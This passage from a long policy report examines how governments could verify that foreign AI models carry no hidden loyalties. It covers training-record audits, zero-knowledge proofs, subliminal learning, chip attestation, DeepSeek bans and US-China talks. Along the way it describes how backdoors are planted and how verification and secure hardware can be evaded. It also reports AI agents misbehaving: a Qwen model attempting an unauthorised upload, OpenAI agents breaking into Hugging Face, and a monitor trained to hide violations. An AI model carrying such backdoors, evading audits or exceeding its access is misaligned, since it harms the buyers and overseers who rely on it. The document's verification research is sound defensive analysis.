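If the developer altered m segments and the verifier repeats a share s of all segments, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. If the developer altered 50 segments, the chance is about 39 per cent when the verifier repeats 1 per cent of all segments, and about 92 per cent when it repeats 5 per cent. If the developer altered only one, the chances are 1 and 5 per cent.

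A backdoor may require very few changes to the training data. If a developer secretly added 250 malicious documents, each in a different segment of the training run, a verifier who repeated 1 per cent of the segments would have about a 92 per cent chance of detecting the tampering. If all 250 were in one segment, the chance would be 1 per cent, though later training might remove the backdoor.

### Cheaper tests for the whole run

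Repeating the whole training run would take a verifier too much compute, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a lighter test for every segment. They noticed that a model is briefly unusually good at predicting text it has just seen in training. If the developer's record is true, this effect should appear at the checkpoint right after the text. The verifier tests about 1 per cent of the examples in each segment. Together with the paper's other new checks, this takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

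In experiments with small language models, the test exposed invented checkpoints, records spliced from two runs, and data the developer claimed to have used but had skipped. It could not detect undisclosed extra data, because the verifier did not have that data to test. Repeating the affected segment of training revealed the addition, but only if the verifier picked the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors planted with a small amount of data or by slightly editing the weights.

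They also force the developer to derive its random numbers from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. These numbers determine the starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing one character of the data changes all the numbers. This should help against the white-box backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, which a developer plants by tampering only with the random numbers. A developer could still try one dataset after another, but it would be very unlikely to find numbers that hid a working secret key.

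The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training, when someone might well try to plant a loyalty.

### Making two machines agree

Verifiers originally had to accept results that were close but not identical, because different chips give slightly different answers to the same calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into parts and add them in different orders, and the differences grow over thousands of updates. A cheat can hide a small change within the margin the verifier allows.

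*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove this margin. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds the result after each stage. If a number is close to the boundary between rounding up and down, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. On three types of Nvidia chip, the trainer and auditor got identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 20 to 40 per cent longer.

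Disputes are also easier to settle when results should be identical. An auditor repeats the whole run and compares the final fingerprint with the developer's. If the fingerprints differ, the two sides compare checkpoints from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the part where they diverged, and so on. With 100,000 checkpoints, they need about 17 comparisons to find where the disagreement began. A neutral country without the computing power to train the model could then repeat that short stretch and decide who is right. But Srivastava and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the auditor the weights and data, which a developer may refuse to do for a rival state.

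Researchers have since repeated training steps exactly on larger models. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, which the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can repeat any of its roughly 81,000 steps, even on an ordinary computer with a different type of chip. Many volunteers can each check a few steps. However, they need Gensyn's own software, which the company calls proprietary. A rival state would want to write an independent version, for the same reason that diverse double-compiling uses an unrelated compiler.

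Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the verifier's work further. A small program on the developer's machine adds a signed entry to a record after every update, including a short fingerprint of the weights, and immediately repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. In tests, the method caught nearly all added, removed or swapped data when the amounts were large enough to poison a model and spread evenly through training. But the method depends on the developer being unable to forge, copy or modify the program, and a government with skilled engineers and full control of the machine would be the most likely to succeed in doing so.

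*ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It exactly reproduced all 2,100 tested steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the researchers left the starting model's fingerprint out of the record, a trainer could swap that model undetected. A buyer who pays a domestic firm to adapt a foreign model therefore needs a fingerprint of the original as well as a record of the changes.

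| Method | Largest model | Extra training time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters | 20–40% | No test on training spread over many machines |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About five times as long | Weaker model, trained on about a tenth of the usual data |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% | Trust in a program on the developer's machine |
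| *ReplayAudit* | 14 billion | 9–11% per step | Short runs of fine-tuning only |

The models in these experiments were all much smaller than the most capable ones. Training a leading model can cost far more than $100 million. At that price, a developer might accept 10 or 20 per cent more in return for foreign sales, but few would pay $500 million to make every step repeatable.

### Proving it without showing the data

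A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed the declared training procedure without revealing its data or weights. The developer first publishes fingerprints of the data and weights, then produces a mathematical proof about them. In the *zkLLMPoT* (2026) scheme, for example, a developer cannot secretly substitute other weights, change the declared design, or claim a result on public text that the weights do not achieve. Anyone can check the proof with much less computing power than the developer uses.

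This takes the developer a lot of computing time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer, because training takes a long time, involves randomness, and consists of steps that each depend on the last. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one update of an image model with about 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. Their own method took six seconds to train and audit the same update. If proof time grew only in proportion to parameter count, the 2024 system would need about 15 days to prove one such update of a model with 10 billion parameters.

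Newer methods save time by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. The developer needs about 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step, depending on the size of the add-on, and the verifier can check the proof on a laptop in about 8 milliseconds. At 17 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. This could already suit a firm that adapts a foreign model for a ministry, but it would not prove how the original model was made.

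Zero-knowledge proofs could also let an auditor ask questions about data it cannot see. Once the developer has published the fingerprints, the auditor can ask, for instance, how many documents came from a certain source, and get an answer with a proof that it is correct. But the auditor has to choose the right question, and nobody knows one that identifies planted data in general.

### Was the declared training harmless?

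A perfect record would establish that the developer used only the declared data. Donaghy and colleagues note that an audit of this kind does not remove a model's biases, though it can expose a backdoor planted with undisclosed data. A backdoor planted with disclosed data would pass the audit, because the verifier would repeat the poisoned steps and get exactly the recorded weights.

Inspectors could search the declared data for suspicious material, but some data can pass on a disposition without containing any. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered out everything but numbers. A harmful disposition could pass between models in the same way, and neither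 a person reading the data nor a filter searching for dangerous words would detect it.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not share a starting model, which limits what an attacker can do with it. A developer that trains on text written by a model should therefore record which model wrote it, and auditors should be especially careful if that model is related to the one in training. They would then have to ask how the model that wrote the text was trained. The same applies to models that score answers during post-training, since a biased scorer could reward a loyalty that no document mentions.

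An honest developer can also collect data that somebody else has poisoned, as when DeepSeek trained on text that Pliny the Liberator had placed in public code repositories. An accurate training record would list the text but would not show that it was poisoned or who wrote it. A dishonest developer could post malicious documents on the public internet under a false name, collect them with the rest of its data, and keep a truthful record. If somebody discovered the resulting backdoor, the developer could claim to be the victim.

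A verified record would still help inspectors after a failure. If a model misbehaved in service, they could search the training data for documents likely to have caused the behaviour, remove them and retrain a small model to see whether it disappeared. They could also use the poisoned examples to work out the trigger, as Kaneko did in experiments. Without a verified record, a developer could hand over a cleaned copy of the data and claim it was the original.

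### China's questions about the H20

All these checks rely on chips to calculate correctly, and attestation also relies on them to keep their signing keys secret. The most widely used chips with attestation come from American companies such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia. A Chinese ministry that accepted attestation from an American data centre would therefore rely on the honesty of both an American chip maker and the AI developer.

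China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to ask about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so it had an economic reason to raise doubts about Nvidia's.

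David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, defended the company's denial by arguing that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. This is a sensible reason not to build one, but the H20 is too complex for customers to check whether it has one. Nvidia also supplies the software that controls its chips, so a chip that had no hidden functions in 2025 could gain one through an update.

The American proposals that the regulator mentioned were real. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, to catch smuggling. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

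One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a signed request. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal must travel both ways. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer unless somebody extracts the signing key and uses it in another machine. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from response times.

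A location check can work without giving anyone remote control of the chip. But a Chinese buyer cannot easily verify that the software answering location requests would not also carry out a shutdown command. American officials' efforts to enforce export rules this way therefore make it harder for American firms to convince Chinese customers that only the customer can control the chips.

### When secure hardware fails

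The owner of a machine may also be able to break its protection. In 2025 academic researchers with physical access to the machines extracted signing keys from secure processors made by Intel and AMD, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The manufacturers replied that they had not designed these products to resist such attacks. A state that hosts an AI system for a foreign customer has the same physical access, with as much time and money as it needs.

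Someone with a stolen key can sign a false statement that an approved model is running. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all the guarantees of a protected training system if an attacker extracts the key from even one of its chips. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, but they can cancel a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft. Seals, cameras and on-site inspections could make it harder to open a machine unnoticed.

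Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on secure hardware from several manufacturers. If an American and a Chinese chip both confirmed the same model and score, anyone faking the result would have to compromise both chips. But the developer would have to load its weights onto both, so a leak from either would expose them. Open-weight models avoid this risk because their weights are already public.

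### What a buyer can ask for now

Fingerprints already work for any file a buyer holds, and attestation works on commercial hardware, within that hardware's limits. Records of how developers train the largest models are much less advanced. Banerjee and Aarne divide the defence of AI systems into four parts: securing where developers build them, checking the data, testing the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They consider all four "significantly underdeveloped" and doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough investment. They recommend that the American government organise exercises in which private security firms try to poison leading models, to show developers how much gets past their filters.

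*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, so that a developer could not easily invent a different training history later. In June 2025 it estimated that this mechanism would take one to five years to develop. It also proposes that a developer send its full training record to a data centre both sides trust. The data centre would repeat parts of the run without giving the rival a copy.

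Nobody can create such evidence after training ends. A ministry that expects to buy a model in two years should therefore ask the developer now to fingerprint its data before training begins, save checkpoints and random numbers throughout, and record the source of any text that another model wrote. Keeping these records requires little beyond storage, and the developer need not show them to anyone until the two sides agree on who may inspect them.

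## What governments have done: bans, approvals and talks

Governments have had to decide whether to restrict foreign-made AI systems before anyone could verify whom those systems serve. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China have all restricted them, but none has published proof that a model was secretly loyal to its maker's government. Their official reasons mostly concern facts that are easier to establish, such as where a company keeps its data and which laws it must obey.

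### The American order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, signed an order barring civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requiring them to remove any they already had. Most accounts give that date, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The public learned of the order only on 19 October, a day before the Federal Register printed the notice.

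Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier when an inter-agency council recommends it. The Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or extract data. Officials therefore have to show only that this could happen. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order does not cover national security systems, which have their own rules, or private companies' general use of DeepSeek.

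International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists the department's reasons. DeepSeek has servers in China, where the law gives the government wide access to private companies' systems. It collects personal data when users open accounts, and may track them. Federal staff could send sensitive information to China in their prompts. The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and the department cited flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app as evidence. CyberScoop points out that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

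All but the last of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own online service. An agency that ran the downloaded weights on an isolated machine would send DeepSeek nothing, and flaws in a phone app are not evidence about the weights. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, which could include programs that run entirely on American servers. The department's reasons are much weaker for those products. But a broad rule is easier to enforce, because an agency can check a supplier's name more quickly than it can find out where each product sends its data.

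The order changed little for most agencies. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and NASA, the Navy and the Commerce Department also barred it, as NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports. By June, the Agriculture Department had recorded only one attempt to reach the service, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses have more to do. They must look for DeepSeek in whatever they supplied to civilian agencies or used in the work, and report it within three business days of finding it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

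### Taiwan's ban and China's approval rule

Taiwan acted earlier, on 31 January 2025, when its Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, citing cross-border data transfers and possible leaks. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed the ban for government departments on 3 February. Taiwan's National Security Bureau published its tests of five Chinese systems only later that year, so the ban did not depend on them. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 over similar concerns, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

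Since 15 August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt tools that a company uses only internally. A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment, in which the company assembles at least 2,000 test questions and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Anyone who builds such a service on another developer's model must use one that the regulator has registered, which in practice has kept American models out of Chinese public chatbots.

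In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes how Chinese regulators first used registration and testing to control what AI systems publish. They later extended these methods to labelling AI-generated content and to companion chatbots, and are now working on safeguards for agents. But a foreign model could give the approved answer to every political question and still have a backdoor.

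China's Ministry of State Security has also warned people who use American models through unofficial resellers, TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports. Some resellers offer Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. The ministry's concerns include weak encryption, stored data, possible backdoors and sellers who supply a different model from the one advertised. These warnings about resellers are sensible, but they are not evidence that the American developers planted anything. The Chinese notice about Claude Code went further, because its accusation was against Anthropic's own software.

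### When Anthropic had to disable two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Three days later the US government sent the company an export control order that restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered every foreign national, even those inside the United States, and forced the company to disable both models worldwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026). Anthropic may have cut off Americans as well because online services usually don't know their customers' nationalities.

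MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. When OpenAI cut off developers in China in 2024, buyers in allied countries could assume that only rivals risked losing access. The June order protected a ministry in London or Tokyo no more than one in Beijing. It cut off access without anyone tampering with the models, and Anthropic could not have prevented this by promising its customers uninterrupted service.

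Days after the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to the leading ones, and its shares rose by as much as 48 per cent. Jake Sotiriadis, the former US Air Force intelligence officer who wrote the Washington Examiner article, warns that a downloaded Chinese model still leaves its user dependent on Beijing's technology and on choices made in training. He wants Washington to offer allies lasting access under published rules and to let them run some American models on their own machines.

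Access to Chinese models may not last either. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report in November 2026 that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, buyers would keep only the weights they had already downloaded. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

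### Running Chinese models on American servers

Many companies run Chinese open-weight models on servers in their own country instead of using the developer's service. The joint House report describes some American examples. Airbnb, a short-term rental company, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

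| Risk | With the developer's own service | With a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or its government obtains users' data | Present | Largely removed, if the copy has no outside connection |
| The developer withdraws or changes the model without warning | Present | Removed for that version |
| Someone has planted a behaviour in the weights | Present | Still present |
| The model is politically slanted or writes insecure code | Present | Still present, though further training may reduce it |
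| Whoever runs the servers makes mistakes or tampers with the model | Depends on the developer | Depends on the buyer or its hosting company |

A buyer gets the first of these benefits only by controlling the model's connections. Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing failed because Cohere's test machine had no outside connection, and a copy on an ordinary office network might have succeeded. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks model files by their cryptographic fingerprints. It also accepts only secure file formats, since some others can run hidden code when opened. These precautions limit what a disloyal model could do, but they would not stop it from giving a slanted summary that looked ordinary.

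Some users don't know they have a Chinese model. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This became public only after an independent developer identified Kimi K2.5, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees want a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models and other components in a product.

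Their report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The committees compare these models with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove from American networks. DoorDash's experience suggests that replacing a model is usually easier. The company estimated that one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months to replace, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

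Yeni Safak reports that the investigation did not establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or data leak because of a Chinese model. Congress had not enacted the proposals when the report appeared. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the investigation's account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren replies that this is presumably true of any AI system.

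The committees also point to a breach of several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on official use would not have protected those banks, because an attacker can still download the model. A Chinese model can also be useful in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, an open model from Zhipu helped contain them, according to Xiao.

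### When the benefit justifies the risk

A simple rule helps explain why a government might allow a foreign model in one office and forbid it in another. The government should use the model only if B > q × L, where B is the benefit of using it instead of the best alternative, q is the probability that it still has a hidden loyalty after inspection, and L is the expected loss if it does.

In the earlier illustration, a clean audit reduced a ministry's suspicion from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent, or to 0.6 per cent if the audit was very good. Suppose the ministry could use the system to translate published laws or to write software for the power grid. The benefit is 1 in either case, but the loss would be 10 for the translation and 1,000 for the software.

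| Use | Expected loss if q = 5.5% | Expected loss if q = 0.6% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating published laws (L = 10) | 0.55 | 0.06 | Use the model in both cases |
| Writing power grid software (L = 1,000) | 55 | 6 | Reject it in both cases |

For the power grid, the expected loss is six times the benefit even after the better audit. The ministry would have to reduce q below 0.1 per cent. If q starts at 10 per cent, the audit would have to catch more than 99 per cent of hidden loyalties. No experiment has come close to showing that auditors can do this with a large model.

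The ministry might do better to reduce L. If engineers reviewed the grid software and could switch it off quickly, L might fall from 1,000 to 100. With q at 0.6 per cent, the expected loss would then be 0.6, so the model would be worth using if the review cost less than the remaining 0.4.

Under the same rule, a buyer might reasonably choose the model it trusts less. Suppose a European ministry puts the chance of a hidden loyalty at 1 per cent for a hosted American model and 5.5 per cent for a downloaded Chinese one. It also sees a 10 per cent chance that Washington will cut off the American model, causing a loss of 5. For translation, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 with the American model and 0.55 with the Chinese one, so the ministry should choose the Chinese model if both offer the same benefit. For the power grid, the expected loss is 10.5 with the American model and 55 with the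 Chinese one, so the American model would be safer, though neither would be safe enough.

Companies can apply the rule correctly and still leave their country exposed. For example, 10,000 companies might each gain 1 from using the same model and lose 10 if it acted against them. If the chance of that is 5.5 per cent, each company should use the model, because its expected loss is only 0.55. But if someone triggered all the copies on the same day, deliveries, payments and customer support might fail together and cost the country another 100,000 on top of the companies' own losses of 100,000. The expected national loss would then be 5.5 per cent of 200,000, or 11,000, which is more than the combined benefit of 10,000. No single company has a reason to count the extra loss, so a government may need to limit how many important services rely on one model.

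The values of q and L are guesses, and officials can choose them to support a decision they have already made. But if officials have to state their guesses, others can see whether a disagreement is about the evidence or the harm. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", which fits the rule. Their later proposal to bar Chinese models from all federal contract work fits it less well, because the ban would cover even a contractor that only summarises public documents.

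### Security claims and industrial policy

China's foreign ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade, TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports. The American push may also have commercial motives, because restricting Chinese models would protect the market position of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

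The commercial stakes are large. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through a programming interface. The joint House report ranks the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees are open about their economic aim, and their first recommendation is a national programme to build American open-weight models. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department for a ban on Chinese models at agencies and contractors because "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. In the same letter, he asked the administration to support American open models.

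A security concern can be real even when a government also has an economic motive. A good domestic model also improves security, because it leaves less reason to accept the risk of a foreign one. A better test of the charge is whether a rule matches the risk it claims to address. The DeepSeek order partly passes, since it covers government systems, where the potential losses are high, and leaves private users alone. But it does not name Alibaba or Moonshot, which are subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek. A bipartisan bill of June 2025 would have been more consistent, because it covered AI systems from all foreign adversaries (AP, *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*, 2025).

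Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a general ban on open-weight models could also conflict with the American constitution's protection of free speech. He and another analyst think procurement rules and published findings about security risks would be more practical. Officials can also discourage companies without banning anything. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described how a government could create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Unlike a vague warning, published findings give a developer claims it can answer.

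Cursor has told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It did not cite a flaw in Kimi. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch.

China's security claims also coincide with its economic interests. It questioned the security of Nvidia's H20 chip when it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and its approval rule protects domestic chatbots from American competition. A third country should therefore ask both governments for evidence that its own experts can check.

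### Costly signals and spirals of suspicion

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd examined how rivals can come to trust each other. In his account, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if the other side does, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit the other's cooperation. Promises reveal little, because both kinds of state would make them. A state can reassure a rival with a "costly signal", a concession that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but an untrustworthy one would not. In 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, which a state planning to attack Western Europe would have needed.

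An AI developer could send such a signal by opening its training records to foreign inspectors. Any developer that did so would expose trade secrets, but a dishonest one would also risk being caught. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer is dishonest, and expects 80 per cent of honest developers and 20 per cent of dishonest ones to offer access. The offer alone would lower the buyer's estimate to about 2.7 per cent, and a refusal would raise it to about 31 per cent. If most honest developers also refused, to protect their secrets, a refusal would be much weaker evidence of dishonesty.

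Publishing a model's weights is weaker evidence of a developer's trustworthiness than it seems. The developer gives up something valuable but gains users, and a developer that had planted a loyalty in the model would want it to spread widely. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Chinese developers, trustworthy or not, therefore have a reason to publish their weights.

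Other scholars worry more about spirals, in which each state mistakes its rival's defensive steps for hostile ones. Robert Jervis described this danger in 1976. Xiao sees a similar pattern in AI, with American restrictions and threats of sanctions on one side and China's notice about Claude on the other. She fears the cycle could undermine the talks, and suggests that governments avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

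Kydd acknowledges that trustworthy states can end up in conflict, but argues that conflict should make observers more suspicious of the states involved. He thinks most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was untrustworthy. A ban on a rival's AI models is only weak evidence that a state is untrustworthy. Two honest governments following the adoption rule would each keep the other's models out of its power grid, even if each saw only a 0.6 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty. A ban on low-risk uses would be better evidence of hostility or protectionism. A government can make a spiral of mistrust less likely by publishing its reasons for a ban, limiting the ban to uses where the loss would be large, and stating what evidence would lead it to lift the ban.

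### The US-China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say it went badly because the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not set up a way to check compliance.

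Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and in Washington in September they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Before their next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

On 16 November, three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Xiao had warned against this kind of timing, though Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits to avoid insulting his hosts.

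Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by China's account, agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. That day Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They are likely to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

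The value of the incident channel depends on details that were still unsettled before the Shenzhen meeting. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would define an incident and who would answer on each side. Different officials would have to handle a stolen model and an intrusion by an AI agent. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She also notes that companies have most of the expertise while governments have the authority to act, so a contact in a ministry may have to call a laboratory before answering.

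A quick call could prevent retaliation for an accident, but it could not prove that the event was accidental. In October 2026, investigators in California reported that a group of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged unintended browsing but said it had found no deliberate targeting, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). A company or government that had ordered the activity could say the same. The channel would build more trust if the caller also handed over logs that the other side could check, or reported its own failures before anyone else noticed them. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal problems that might hurt their reputation. A laboratory that disclosed a problem despite that risk would send a stronger signal.

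Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each test and regulate their own models for their own reasons and share some of their methods. He does not expect the two governments to believe each other's promises, but detailed technical discussion can still show whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it. Such discussion is needed because Trump told CBS that "China has no guardrails", while Sheehan describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world.

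MacCarthy and Schonander also favour a modest exchange, and would keep chip exports and access to American models off the agenda. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements to place some limits on both countries' AI development. Such limits would need much stronger verification than an exchange of methods does.

Parallel testing suits dangers that both governments want to avoid, such as a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, because neither gains if the other's tests fail. Hidden loyalty is different, because one government may want the other's tests to miss it. If an American agency explained exactly how it looks for loyalty to Beijing, a Chinese developer could train a model to pass. The two governments could safely share general standards, such as how many programs to test and how to control for the customer's name, while keeping their prompts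 secret.

Unofficial talks can prepare some of this work. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao is deputy director, have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which could help officials agree on what counts as an incident. They cannot make commitments for either government or open a company's training records. Xiao writes that researchers from the two countries now have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry taking part could make it harder to travel later.

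## Proposals for an AI system that two rivals could both trust

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the AI models each may train. They might want an AI system to monitor the agreement, since it could read the records of every large data centre far faster than human inspectors. During the negotiations, they might also want an AI adviser to forecast how a proposed limit would affect each side. Either government would gain a great deal by rigging such a system, so each would want evidence that the other had not done so.

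An AI system that monitors for violations is easier to trust than one that gives advice, because its alarms can specify a building and a date for people to investigate. But nobody may notice if it misses a violation, so a saboteur would train it not to report violations. An adviser's forecast may take years to prove right or wrong, and a slight bias towards one country could pass for an honest difference of judgement.

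### Two national systems that agree

The two governments could each train their own adviser and put the same question to both. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this would be relatively easy once AI is a mature technology, because each side could build its system from textbook methods and would not need the other's weights. He described roughly how it might work:

1. Each side trains a model to predict facts about the world as accurately as possible.
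2. It examines the model's internal activity to find out what the model treats as true, which may differ from what it says.
3. The two sides compare the answers.

Shulman expects honest systems to converge, much as scientists whose religions have incompatible creation stories agree on when dinosaurs lived. If an American and a Chinese system both forecast that a limit would leave the United States a year ahead, each government would have that forecast from a system it controls. But researchers cannot yet carry out the second step reliably.

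Each side would also want to know whether its adviser forecasts well. It could test this by training a model on text from before, say, 2022 and asking it what happened that year. This works for questions with many separate outcomes, such as the careers of a million workers, but less well for wars and treaties, because there is only one history and its large events affect one another. In Shulman's example, a model that learns from its mistakes about the 2008 recession also learns something about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those are no longer a fair test.

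The arrangement is weakest when one side has a large lead, which is also when the other side most needs reliable advice. The trailing side's system may not understand the leader's technology well enough to judge a deal about it. If the two systems disagreed, the trailing government could not tell whether the foreign system was lying or its own system was wrong. The two sides may also disagree on the size of the lead, as DeepSeek and CAISI did about how far V4 Pro trailed the American models.

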